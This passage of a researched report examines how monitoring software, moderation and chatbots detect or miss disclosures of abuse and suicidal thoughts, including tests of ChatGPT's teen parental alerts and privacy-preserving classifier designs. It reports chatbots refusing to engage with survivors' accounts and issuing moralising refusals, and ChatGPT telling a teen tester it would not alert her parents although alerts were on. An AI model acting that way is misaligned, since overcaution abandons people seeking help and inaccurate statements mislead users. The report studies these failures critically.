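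Vendors also say they are reducing errors. Lightspeed, for example, says in a statement on the Knight Institute's website that it combines AI with trained human specialists to minimise false alerts. In Lawrence, officials adjusted Gaggle's settings after the photography incident. Neither Lightspeed nor Lawrence gives error rates from before and after, so parents can't tell whether the changes removed false alarms or real cases.

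### Accounts of abuse that platforms hide or remove

Most moderation software is built to detect harmful content, and an account of abuse uses much of the same language as the abuse itself. When a platform removes a survivor's post as violent or sexual content, that is also a false positive, but for a rule violation rather than a disclosure.

Meta removes descriptions of non-consensual sexual touching unless a survivor, or someone supporting a survivor, has shared them. To apply that rule to "He put his hand under my skirt on the night bus", a moderator or classifier must recognise the sentence as a disclosure. Otherwise, the platform deletes the post.

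In *Off-limits*, Matlach and Castillo (2025) of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched TikTok for the word "rape" in English, German, French and Hungarian from four countries, using a browser without an account. TikTok blocked the English word in the UK and Germany and offered links to support, but it showed ordinary results in France and Hungary. It blocked the German word in all four countries, with a notice about its community guidelines and no offer of help. It did not block the French or Hungarian words in any of them. TikTok's rules allow sex education, so Matlach and Castillo call the complete blocks overblocking.

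A woman in Berlin who searches TikTok in German after an assault is told only that her search term may break the rules. Many people who post about sexual violence avoid the word "rape". English speakers write "grape", and French speakers use a purple heart or circle. Matlach and Castillo think overblocking has probably encouraged this, but they tested searches and did not measure how many survivors' posts TikTok removes. Evidence on removal comes mostly from creators' own reports, and platforms deny secretly limiting the reach of posts.

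Human review does not reliably prevent such removals. In August 2026 the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions, ruled on two videos of sexual harassment on buses, one from India and one from Brazil. In each, a woman had filmed the man sitting beside her. The videos were not quite disclosures, because a news organisation and a self-described journalist had posted them. The board's *Posts Condemning Bus Harassment* (2026) found that Meta should have left both up behind a warning screen. Meta had restored them only after the board took the cases.

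The board member Nighat Dad writes in *Sexual Violence Awareness-Raising Posts Should Not Be Buried* that the Indian video had gone through four rounds of human review and the Brazilian one two. Dad blames the rules rather than the number of checks. Meta allows awareness-raising footage of unwanted touching if it has no "sensational context", but does not define that phrase for users or moderators. The restored videos were still restricted, because Meta automatically stops recommending anything behind its "sensitive" screen. Posters can't appeal against that and may not know about it.

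### Chatbots that decline to talk about abuse

A chatbot can mistake a disclosure for a request for something dangerous. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) observes that people who mention self-harm to a language model are usually expressing distress, not asking for harmful help. It distinguishes refusing to assist with harm from refusing to engage with the person. A chatbot can decline to give dangerous information and still ask what has happened.

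The highest refusal rate comes from *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, in which small Llama models refused an average of 44% of requests to analyse interviews with survivors of gun violence, most often because they treated the survivors' descriptions as too graphic. Some responses were worded as refusals to discuss content that "promotes or glorifies violence". Explicit language and African American English often led to refusal, and one racial slur almost always did, even though the speakers were not using it as an insult. The rate varied widely between prompts, and the requests came from researchers using small models, so the average does not show how often a current chatbot would refuse a survivor.

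Tests with invented messages from children suggest that newer models refuse more selectively. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) tested six models on five situations. In one, a child says that someone is abusing a named friend and asks how to keep it secret. All six models recognised the harm and refused, and this response appeared only once in the other four situations. Refusing to help hide abuse is defensible, but a refusal alone does not make the friend safer and may lead the child to conclude that the subject is forbidden.

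Some risky requests also hint at abuse. For *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026), child-safety experts compared pairs of chatbot responses. In one scenario, a child wants to leave home unnoticed with a little brother, and one chatbot refuses while the other answers. Running away is dangerous, but a child who wants to take a brother along may be trying to protect him from someone. A refusal avoids giving bad advice, but it also ends the conversation in which the child might have explained why they wanted to leave.

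The tone of a refusal can add to the harm. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) warns that moralising refusals may deepen the distress of people with suicidal thoughts, who often already feel shame. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes a long, supportive conversation in which the chatbot suddenly switches to a scripted line and a crisis number. Some users have called this a rejection and said they had to fight the chatbot for empathy. The paper proposes that such a refusal could itself raise the risk of physical harm. That is plausible, but the evidence is users' accounts, not a measured effect.

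### Stigma and trust after a false alarm

Even after staff dismiss a flag, it can affect how they treat later alerts about the same student. Jackie Starke, a technology director in New Franklin, told The Pitch that some students move up the priority list when they trigger an alert because they have a history of alerts that could have been serious. Repeated correct flags justify concern, but if staff also count false alarms, each one makes the next look more credible.

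Student Privacy Compass warns that staff may treat flagged students as potentially violent, although most people with mental health problems are not violent. Flagged students may also feel targeted. Two years after her arrest, the girl in Tennessee was still terrified of meeting one of the arresting officers.

False alarms probably affect some students more than others. Those without a computer at home do more of their private writing on school devices, where software can flag it. English learners may use a phrase that means something different to a reviewer. In CDT's 2024 survey, 55% of LGBTQ+ students said that monitoring had got them or another student into trouble for something online, compared with 41% of other students. The survey does not show whether those flags were wrong.

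Distrust may be the most damaging result, since the software is supposed to lead students to help. In CDT's 2022 survey, about half of students said they were not comfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew they were being monitored. That finding concerns monitoring in general, and no study appears to have tracked whether wrongly flagged students ask for help less often afterwards. A district could start by asking the students it had called in by mistake whether they would go to the same counsellor again.

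## False negatives and the harm they do

A school can talk to a student its monitoring software flagged by mistake, but it has no list of the students the software missed. Evidence about misses comes mostly from testers who type invented disclosures and count the responses, and occasionally from families who find a relative's messages after their death. In a 2024 essay in Time, researchers who had interviewed school staff and parents about monitoring software wrote that no study had looked at how many at-risk students it fails to flag.

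### How disclosures get past the software

Many people hint before they say anything outright. "Gave my plants to the neighbour, she'll do better by them" could hint at suicidal thoughts or come from someone moving house. *TherapyProbe* (2026) used simulated users to test three mental-health chatbots that had passed tests with direct statements of suicidal thoughts. All three failed to treat the conversation as a crisis when the simulated users revealed such thoughts indirectly over several turns, as did all six models in a follow-up test. Software labelled the failures, and about 82% of its "crisis failure" labels were correct on a check set, so some of the individual failures are doubtful.

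The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* examined chatbots' ratings in four studies that compared them with clinical benchmarks. The chatbots generally rated the lowest and highest levels of risk adequately but failed at intermediate levels, although in two of the four studies they also underrated the most serious cases. The studies tested older models, such as GPT-4o.

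People also play down their disclosures, as in "It was only a shove, and I'd been winding him up all day," or take them back, as in "forget it, I was joking."

Evidence of emotional abuse may be spread over many messages, such as "He gave me my phone back today" and "I'm allowed to see my sister on Sundays now". Suppose that 1% of the posters on a relationship forum have a controlling partner, and that they write messages like these four times as often as everyone else. One such message raises the odds that a poster has a controlling partner from 1:99 to 4:99, or about 4%. Five of them, if each counts as separate evidence, raise the odds to 1,024:99, or 91%. Software that scores each message separately never gets past 4%. Combining the messages requires keeping a record of each poster, which was one of the objections to Radar.

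Someone who describes abuse in a post may not think of it as abuse, and a classifier that only reads the post can't ask questions to learn more. In *From needs assessment to usability testing*, a study of the domestic-violence chatbot AinoAid, interviewees recommended that the chatbot start with open questions, avoid the word "violence" and explore the situation gradually.

Posters who write "grape" for "rape" to get past a platform's filters may also get past software that looks for disclosures. A word list misses the substitute until somebody adds it, and a trained model misses it unless its training examples included it or the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear. Ha and colleagues found low recall for sexual abuse even in undisguised text, so a platform that overblocks the subject makes these disclosures even harder to detect.

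A text classifier also receives little of what people post as images or audio. For a photograph of a packed bag behind a door, captioned "soon", it receives only the caption. It receives a voice message as a transcript, which leaves out the speaker's crying.

Detection software also misses people who never disclose in writing, or who do so somewhere it doesn't monitor. *Development and evaluation of LLM-based suicide intervention chatbot* notes that many people with suicidal thoughts are reluctant to seek help. Suppose that of 100 pupils at risk of suicide, 40 ever mention it on a school account, and the software flags 80% of those 40. The vendor can truthfully report a sensitivity of 80%, but the school learns of only 32 of the 100 pupils.

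### Common Sense Media's test of ChatGPT's parental alerts

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds, including alerts to linked parents. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published on 7 October, tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand which mental-health prompts warranted a crisis resource, such as a helpline number.

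| Test | Accounts | What testers typed | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | One linked account, aged 13, used for weeks | 990 prompts, 541 warranting a crisis resource | Two, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure |
| After the launch | Another linked account, aged 13, used for weeks | 450 prompts, 251 warranting a crisis resource | Two, each within an hour of testing on its topic |
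| New accounts | More than a dozen, linked, with no chat history | Explicit conversations lasting from under 5 minutes to an hour | None |

Two alerts for 251 prompts should not be read as a sensitivity below 1%, because the prompts covered many conditions, and a message about low mood can warrant a helpline number without warranting an email to a parent. The system also had little reason to send 250 emails about one child. Of the two alerts after the launch, one concerned suicide and self-harm and the other disordered eating, so by that account the system did detect both subjects. Its faults were that neither alert gave the time of the conversation and that it sent no further alerts on either subject, although the testers kept writing about both.

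The tests on new accounts are the stronger evidence. Testers posed as four teenagers, one suicidal, one self-harming and two with eating disorders. All four disclosed this plainly from the first few exchanges, but no parent received an alert. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on a history of sensitive conversations and not on how serious a message is. A teenager who has asked only homework questions for two years might then be no better protected when they first disclose than someone who joined that day.

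OpenAI disputed this, saying that much of the alert testing took place before the parent and teenager accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes the company as saying that linking is delayed by identity checks, which are meant to avoid connecting a child to the wrong adult. OpenAI has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once accounts are linked. The same article reports that OpenAI objected that the family controls had not fully launched, which doesn't match what the company told Axios and NPR. Parental controls had existed since September 2025, but alerts about eating disorders went live only on 10 September 2026, so no earlier conversation could have triggered one.

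When OpenAI reviewed a draft, Common Sense Media learned that parent alerts take about three hours to activate after accounts are linked. It checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less time than that and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who led the work, told NPR that several had been linked for longer than the activation period "and still provided no notifications" (NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026)). The published note doesn't give the number. If it was five, a system that alerts parents in more than about 45% of such conversations would have less than a 5% chance of sending no alert in any of them. The result therefore doesn't rule out a system that works much better than the headline suggests but is still too unreliable to depend on.

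The theory about account history is less certain, because the accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had also been linked for weeks. Separating the two explanations would require accounts that had been linked for a month but used only for homework until the day of the test.

The delay is a gap in coverage, regardless of how it affects the test. Parents may well link accounts because something has frightened them, and no alert can arrive that evening.

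One of the four invented teenagers was a 14-year-old whose mother was dead and who lived with an abusive father. He would presumably hold the linked account, and she told ChatGPT that she would be in danger if it contacted him. Common Sense Media counted the lack of an alert as a failure. She did need another adult to know, but alerting her father might have been worse than sending no alert.

In a blog post quoted in eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*, OpenAI accepted that it would sometimes raise a false alarm but thought it "better to act and alert a parent". In one test, ChatGPT told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although alerts were switched on. Some products react faster. Common Sense Media says that in its evaluations of mental-health apps for teenagers, an explicit disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within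 15 minutes. Its *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) rated another popular therapy app an unacceptable risk.

The web version of Common Sense Media's report, *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), discloses that the institute behind it takes money from industry, including makers of some of the products it rates, so the group is neither a disinterested party nor quite an adversary.

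### How chatbots answer the disclosures they receive

Most disclosures to a chatbot reach no one else, so a reply that ignores one is also a miss. Common Sense Media ran 201 prompts that warranted a crisis resource on linked accounts of 13-year-olds, before and after the launch. The table gives the share of replies that named a crisis hotline.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% |
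| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |

The share of replies that referred the teenager to a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource hardly changed, from 77% to 74%, and the share that encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The clinicians who reviewed the replies thought much of the content was sound. The underlying model may have changed between the two periods, so the new teen settings may not explain the drop in hotline referrals.

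OpenAI answered that its own larger-scale data showed hotlines appearing more often to under-18s over the period. That could be true even if ChatGPT was still missing people who needed a hotline, because unneeded referrals also raise the total. ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 ADHD prompts that the clinicians thought didn't need one.

The change that matters most for vague disclosures is that replies ask fewer questions, since asking is the obvious way to find out what an ambiguous message means. Before the launch, nearly every reply to a crisis prompt asked something, often whether the teenager was safe or feeling faint at that moment. Afterwards, 13% did. In another exchange, a tester described hearing voices and going without sleep, then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an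 adult.

Performance was also uneven in other tests. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, 67.5% of direct answers to high-risk prompts included a referral. The share was 73.9% in consumer apps and 64.4% through developer interfaces, so a company that builds on the same model shouldn't assume that its product will behave like the app. The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* describes a study of 29 chatbots in which most offered emergency resources but often got the details wrong. It also cites research in which chatbots showed crisis resources in lower-risk cases but missed high-risk cases that were more obvious.

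*Risk and Refusal* examined why language models reply badly to disclosures. It gave eight models disclosures from three datasets, sometimes telling the model that the message expressed suicidal thoughts and sometimes supplying a protocol written by clinicians. Without this help, the risk came mainly from inattention to the disclosure, alongside refusals to engage. The protocol consistently reduced risk and refusals, which is encouraging because an operator can add a protocol without retraining the model.

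Newer models seem to handle the opening of a conversation well. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a simulated teenage girl began by saying that she was tired of everything and didn't know why she was there. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 checked on her safety in their first reply. The reviewers marked a warning sign in Gemini 3.1 Pro's conversation at turn 11 and in Grok 4.3's at turn 20. Each result comes from a single run. More generally, the paper argues that a warm reply can still do harm, for instance by deepening dependence or making suicidal thoughts seem normal, so scoring replies for warmth would miss that harm. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) likewise found that good short exchanges hid failures in longer ones, where the chatbots lost track of hints.

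Detection of abuse disclosures has been tested much less. The largest group of studies in *AI-Enabled First-Response Support After Sexual and Gender-Based Violence* concerns chatbots, apps and hotline tools for survivors. Someone who opens a domestic-violence chatbot has already identified the problem, so those studies provide little evidence about whether a general chatbot would notice it. *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment* instead had a chatbot ask users structured questions about partner violence, suicide and substance misuse. Common Sense Media asked OpenAI to add trauma-specific resources for disclosures related to post-traumatic stress.

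### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR report, tells her story with her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley. From autumn 2024, Rottenberg used ChatGPT as a therapist, with a prompt she had found on Reddit. Her parents, closest friend and human therapist did not know she was suicidal. Reiley learned of the conversations months after her daughter's death.

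When Rottenberg told ChatGPT that she was having suicidal thoughts, it urged her to seek professional help, suggested a safety plan and gave the number of the national crisis line, so this was not a failure to recognise a disclosure. Nobody else was told. OpenAI had no alerts at the time and introduced Trusted Contact more than a year later. According to WKBW, a Buffalo television station, her prompt had instructed the chatbot not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private. Even a perfect classifier would have made a difference only if its flag had led to a better conversation or brought in another person.

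The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot had responded to Rottenberg's requests and not to her state of mind, and that it should have explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist. Reiley believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have shown more of her distress to the people around her, and might be alive. She may be right, but one case can't establish it, because nobody knows what Rottenberg would have told them otherwise, and she was already hiding her distress from a therapist she saw in person. The case also involved a 2024 version of ChatGPT, so it can't show how current models behave. A contact feature might not have reached her either, because anyone can open a second account with no contact set up, as Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins pointed out.

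### Help that does not come

The most obvious harm is that a person who could have had help doesn't get it. How much they lose depends on what would have followed a flag. If a child's stepfather is hitting her, a counsellor's call to child protection could end the violence, and a missed disclosure may let it continue for months. If an adult mentions an assault from ten years ago, the loss may be a link to a support group. Rottenberg received a crisis number in response to her messages, but NPR could not establish whether she used it.

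### False reassurance

Parents and schools that use detection software may assume that a child is safe when they receive no alert. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told Futurism that parents who believe OpenAI's announcement will think the chatbot "will tell you if your kid is in trouble" (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

Pupils whom the software does not flag may still be at risk. In a school of 1,000 pupils, 117 would have seriously considered suicide at the 11.7% rate found in the Missouri survey. If the software finds 32% of them, as in the earlier example, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 37 pupils correctly and 44 by mistake, and misses 80. Of the 919 pupils it does not flag, 8.7% have seriously considered suicide, only a little below the rate for the whole school. A teacher who stops worrying about unflagged pupils would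 therefore overlook 80 of the 117 at risk.

Parents can also be wrong about whether protections are on. Testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds, wrote about middle school and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but over seven days and about 1,000 prompts it never moved the accounts to the teenage version. Fried reports OpenAI's response that predicting age can take up to two weeks, so the test may have been too short. A parent who saw ChatGPT treat a child as a 13-year-old in its replies would assume the protections were working.

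### Speaking and being ignored

A missed disclosure can hurt the poster even if nobody could have helped. Many survivors of abuse have already told someone and got nowhere. In *Introducing a Chatbot to Support Victim-Survivors of Domestic Abuse*, a woman in Finland described family counsellors and a church worker who had brushed her off and told her to try to get along with the man. She thought a chatbot would try to solve the problem. One that missed her disclosure and changed the subject would repeat the experience she had with the counsellors.

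This harm depends on whether the poster thinks anyone is monitoring their posts. Most people whose tweets Radar scanned didn't know it was doing so, so a tweet it missed felt no different to them from any other. The middle school student near Seattle, by contrast, wrote her message on a monitored account so that staff would read it. If the software had missed it, she could reasonably have concluded that the adults had read it and done nothing. No study seems to have measured how often this happens, or whether those people go on to tell anyone else.

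### Whether a miss costs nothing

One defence of weak detection is that a miss leaves people where they would have been without the system. This is true if nobody changes their behaviour because the system exists. Someone whose tweet Radar missed was in much the same position as before the launch, provided their friends kept reading as usual.

Suppose that parents and teachers would notice 40% of children in trouble unaided. Software finds a share *s*, and the adults, now relying on it, notice a share *b* of the others:

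> share of children noticed = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

Suppose adults notice 40% of cases without the software and become less attentive once it is in use. If the software finds 30% of cases, the combined total stays above 40% unless the adults' own share falls below 14%. If it finds 10%, the total drops below 40% once the adults' share falls below 33%. This assumes that the software and the adults notice cases independently of each other. If the software mostly finds explicit cases that adults would have spotted anyway, it adds less, and a smaller drop in their attention cancels the benefit.

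Software can also increase the total number of children noticed while making some children less likely to be noticed. Suppose adults alone notice 40% of children in trouble. If software finds 30% and adults notice 25% of the rest, the total rises to 47.5%. But a child the software misses now has a 25% chance of being noticed, down from 40%. An operator applying the cost rule should add that loss to the cost of a miss. The loss affects children who hint, use coded words or write nothing the most, because the software is least likely to find them.

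## Safeguards for systems meant to help

One way to make detection safer is to show the result only to the person who wrote the post. A false alarm, such as a poem mistaken for a disclosure, then does little harm. The kind of classifier used to alert schools to students' disclosures can also show students, before they post, which phrases might identify them.

### Tools that work for the poster

In summer 2023, Krsek and colleagues tested a model, trained on Reddit posts, that highlights phrases disclosing something personal, such as age, location or mental health. Each of the 21 American Reddit users in the study brought one post that had raised privacy worries and another that they had published from a throwaway account or had hesitated to publish. They went through the model's highlights one by one in a 75-minute interview.

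The model highlighted 851 phrases. Participants agreed that 58% of them showed a risky disclosure, but changed the wording in only 15% of cases. The low rate of changes isn't necessarily a failure. Among the highlights they agreed with, participants rated the phrases they kept as more important to the post than those they changed (3.7 against 2.6 on a five-point scale) and less risky (2.2 against 3.6). Someone who asks whether an incident counts as assault has to describe it, and the tool let users decide which details to keep.

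Seventeen of the 21 participants said they would use the tool or recommend it. Twelve valued it as a prompt to think again, in some cases even when a highlight made little sense. Participants accepted 65% of highlights that came with a label such as "location" and 46% of those without one. They always saw the unlabelled version first, so practice may explain part of the gap.

Participants rejected highlights mostly because they didn't mind sharing the detail (41% of rejections) or because the highlight was nonsense (31%), as when the model picked out "the" or "him". It also flagged cities in forums about those cities, and ages that posters had deliberately falsified. For survivors, the tool's omissions are more serious than these unwanted highlights. It missed exact dates, quoted messages, and mentions of abuse, harassment and addiction, all of which participants wanted it to catch. One participant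 feared that an estranged relative they had written about would find the post and bombard the account with messages. A man can recognise himself in a detail such as "he threw my keys in the pond after the wedding" even if the post gives no name or age.

Krsek and colleagues invited only people in whose posts the model had detected a disclosure, and nobody tested whether the edited posts were harder to trace. Frequent warnings also lose their effect, so the researchers suggest showing only high-confidence ones, perhaps with a lower threshold for someone hiding from a stalker. If the software sends every draft to a company's server, the company receives even the words that the poster then deletes.

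### Keeping the text on the device

Running the classifier on the poster's phone removes that problem, because the text stays where the poster wrote it and the operator has no store of screenshots to leak. Local processing suits mild responses best, because the phone can show a helpline number without anyone else learning why.

Processing messages on the phone usually reduces accuracy somewhat, since a phone has less computing power than a server. Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning*, knowingly chose a weaker classifier for this reason. The phone may not be private either, if a controlling partner checks it. Local processing also doesn't limit what happens after a message is flagged. If the phone emails a father about the flag, he learns of it even though the company hasn't read the message.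 Privacy experts heavily criticized both Apple and Facebook for scanning tools meant to protect children.

### Masking names before text goes to an outside model

An operator that needs a large language model often has to send text to another company. It can first replace identifying details with placeholders, so that "Daniel hit me again outside Northgate School" becomes "Person 1 hit me again outside Place 1". The operator keeps a record of what each placeholder replaced and uses it to restore the names in the answer. Software for this exists. Krsek and colleagues, for example, used a name recogniser and Microsoft's Presidio, which finds phone numbers and email addresses.

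Masking protects against careless exposure, such as a leaked log that anyone can search for a name, but it is weaker against someone determined to identify the poster. According to research that Krsek and colleagues cite, three demographic details can be enough to single out about 83% of Americans, and a language model has suggested likely names for some of the scientists in partly redacted interviews. Masking more would help, but the details that identify a person are often the ones that reveal the danger. If "uncle" is masked, a reader can't tell whether the alleged abuser is a relative, and a child-protection service needs the child's age to know whether it should handle the case.

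### Training a classifier without collecting the messages

Operators also need real messages to train a classifier, and collecting them creates another store of sensitive text. Federated learning avoids this by sending the model to the messages. Chehbouni and colleagues tested it for detecting grooming, in which an adult gradually lures a child into sexual exploitation. Grooming conversations aren't disclosures, but Chehbouni and colleagues think the method could also work for depression. It has four steps:

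1. A server sends the current model to a sample of phones, along with a small public set of example conversations, balanced between grooming and harmless ones. Most children never meet a groomer, so their phones would otherwise hold only harmless examples.
2. Each phone turns its own conversations into lists of 768 numbers and adjusts the model to fit them.
3. The phone sends back the adjustments but no messages.
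4. The server averages the adjustments, updates the model and starts another round.

The adjustments can still leak, because researchers have shown that it is possible to reconstruct sensitive information from them. Chehbouni and colleagues therefore added random noise under a rule called differential privacy:

> P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

Here x and x′ are two sets of training data that differ only in one person's messages, M is the training procedure, and S is any set of models it might produce. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, any given result is at most about 2.7 times as likely with a child's messages as without them. Someone who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the child's messages were in the training data could raise that estimate to about 2.7% by studying the model, but not much higher.

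The noise can go in at different points, with different costs.

| Training method | What it protects | Recall | Precision | False alarms among harmless conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All messages on one server | Nothing | 95% | 62% | 7% |
| Federated, no noise | Messages stay on the phone | 85% | 79% | 3% |
| Noise in the numbers that represent each text | Each text, even while the phone trains on it | 64% | 84% | 2% |
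| Noise during training on each phone | Each piece of text separately | 86% | 70% | 4% |
| Noise added by the server to the combined adjustments | Everything one person wrote, if the server is trustworthy | 86% | 76% | 3% |

Adding the noise on the server reduces accuracy only slightly and protects a child's whole history, which Chehbouni and colleagues consider essential. But the server receives each phone's adjustments before it adds the noise, so families have to trust whoever runs it.

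The table compares federated learning and central training at different false-alarm rates, which makes federated learning look better. When the researchers set each model's threshold to give false alarms in 1% of harmless conversations, the central model found 83% of the grooming and the federated one 78%. Keeping messages on the phones therefore reduced recall by about five points. The researchers chose those thresholds using the test conversations, which probably inflates both results. The grooming examples also came from adults who had posed as children to catch offenders, and such chats differ from those with real children.

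Neither technique helps when cases are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 involved grooming, only about 7% of the federated model's warnings would be correct, even at the stricter threshold.

Chehbouni and colleagues warn operators against promising too much, because the guarantees of differential privacy differ from privacy as a social norm. Differential privacy treats a person's information as the data that person supplied. If Maya's friend types "Maya's stepdad scares her", the sentence is part of the friend's data, although the secret is Maya's. The noise it adds also hides only whether Maya's messages helped to train the model, not a flag on her account.

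When a system detects grooming, warning only the child may achieve nothing, because victims often trust the groomer. Chehbouni and colleagues accept that telling a guardian or social worker could lead to more reports, but say it would "undoubtedly infringe on the privacy of the victim". They also say police should never use such a system directly, because it could incriminate innocent people, and that sex workers and LGBTQ+ people are among those at particular risk.

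### What RAND learned from schools

What happens after an alert depends mostly on the people who receive it. RAND, an American research organisation, examined this in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), interviewing dozens of people, including school staff, health care providers, parents and advocates.

According to K-12 Dive, an education news site, staff and health care providers said the software had identified students at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would not have found. RAND's report said that alerts "might provide new information that can allow proactive response and save lives".

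Other interviewees described harm. In their essay for TIME, the researchers recount a teacher's story about a school that suspended a student with mental health difficulties instead of sending them to a counsellor. Many schools automatically forwarded suicide alerts to the police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff were available to read them. In many districts, families had to accept monitoring to use a school computer, or buy their own. Interviews can establish that such harms and the rescues happen, but not how often.

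Nobody had followed up flagged students to find out which of them had really been at risk, or documented how schools and police responded and whether the students got care, so the evidence that would settle the matter was missing. *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students*, from the California School Boards Association, reports RAND's recommendations that districts consult their communities, tell families about the software and how to opt out, handle alerts consistently and track what happens to the students. RAND also recommends that developers share data so that others can evaluate their products.

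### One purpose, assessed before launch

Limiting a system to one stated purpose guards against reuse, such as building customer service software from crisis conversations or suspending a student because of a suicide alert. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)*, a 2026 proposal for ethics boards, gives an example statement for a tool that predicts suicide risk among high school students. Under that statement, only counsellors may use the score. The score can prompt a discreet conversation in which the counsellor explains what raised it, and the counsellor may overrule it. The school may not enter the score in the student's official record or use it for discipline, special education placement or external reporting.

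The list of forbidden uses is more useful than a stated purpose such as "student safety", which could justify nearly anything. But the ban on external reporting could conflict with American law, which requires a report if the student tells the counsellor about abuse at home. A workable rule would keep the score inside the school without restricting how the counsellor responds to what the student says.

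An impact assessment is an attempt to work out before launch who could get hurt and how. Samaritans did not carry out a full one for Radar, and a domestic-violence charity would probably have quickly pointed out that abusers could subscribe. For schools, a good start is the set of questions that Jessica Welburn Paige, a lead author of the RAND study, suggests to parents in RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024): what the software collects, who hears about a flag, whether it goes on the student's record, and whether the police could become involved.

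Vendors' websites don't always answer the questions an assessment raises. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* analysed those sites, and UC San Diego summarised the results in *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*. Of the companies, 86% monitor students around the clock and 71% use AI to flag "concerning activity", a term that few of them clearly define. Only 43% use human reviewers, and 29% give students risk scores. The percentages all fit a group of 14 companies, so the sample is small. Still, a school that skipped the assessment could easily buy a scoring system without realising it. The main drawback of an assessment is delay. No study appears to have measured how much harm such assessments prevent.

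### Design with survivors

People who have lived through abuse may react badly to features that seem harmless to a developer. *Trauma-Informed Social Media* (Scott, Marcu and colleagues, 2023) discusses re-traumatisation, in which a situation reproduces the dynamics of the original trauma and brings back the feelings that went with it. A system that overrules a survivor's wishes about whom to tell could re-traumatise them if their partner used to make every decision.

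Trauma-informed design tries to prevent this by borrowing principles from American health services. *Trauma-Informed Computing* (2022) adapts six of them to technology: safety, trust, peer support, collaboration, enablement and intersectionality (attention to how race, gender and other circumstances combine). In a disclosure detector, safety might mean checking that nobody else can see the screen before showing a message about abuse. Trust would require telling users plainly what happens after their text is flagged, and enablement would mean letting them choose who is notified.

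Zheng, Walquist and colleagues spent 12 months building Ube, an app through which users donate accounts of sexual experiences with people they met on dating apps (*It's Not What We Were Trying to Get At*, 2024). The accounts are meant to help train software that detects sexual risk. The team included specialists in nursing, psychology and sexual violence as well as computing.

Specialists disagree about whether survivors should take part directly in design. *Trauma-Informed Computing* recommends relying on other people and existing data where possible, because design interviews can retraumatize survivors. Scott and colleagues want companies to design with users instead of for them. Care workers who stand in for survivors spare them from retelling their stories, but may guess wrongly about what survivors want. Survivors who already work as advocates could provide some of the missing perspective.

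Consultation can also reveal that a product isn't ready. In *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk*, students and school staff assessed a dashboard that used social media data to monitor suicide risk. They saw advantages over the school's existing programme, but the handling of private messages and the prototype's limited functions made them less enthusiastic.

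There is little evidence that trauma-informed design produces safer products. Zheng and colleagues knew of no published guidelines that had been validated by completing a product, and their paper is an account of their own work. Building a chatbot for survivors doesn't guarantee that it is safe either. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, put questions from stalking victims to three general chatbots and two built for survivors. In the sample they checked by hand, 19.6% of the answers contained damaging guidance. For instance, it is normally good advice to change a password, but doing so can alert an abuser who has been using the account. One of the survivor chatbots, HopeChat, did worse than the general ones on several measures.

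### Responses that begin with an offer of help

A graded response limits the damage of a wrong flag by starting with the mildest useful step. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that does this. Its software screens everything students type for signs of self-harm, suicidal or homicidal thoughts, abuse and harassment. When it finds one, the chatbot tells the student it is concerned they are at risk of serious harm and asks if this is right. Students who say yes choose from options that include "worried about someone hurting me" and "someone else needs help".

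If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot asks how severe it is, gives a hotline number, helps write a safety plan and alerts school staff. If the student says no, a clinician reads the chat within 24 hours. Asking the student can supply the context that most false positives lack, such as whose life the essay describes. However, a frightened child who taps "no" may wait a day for the clinician's review, and a clinician still reads the chat of a student who was joking.

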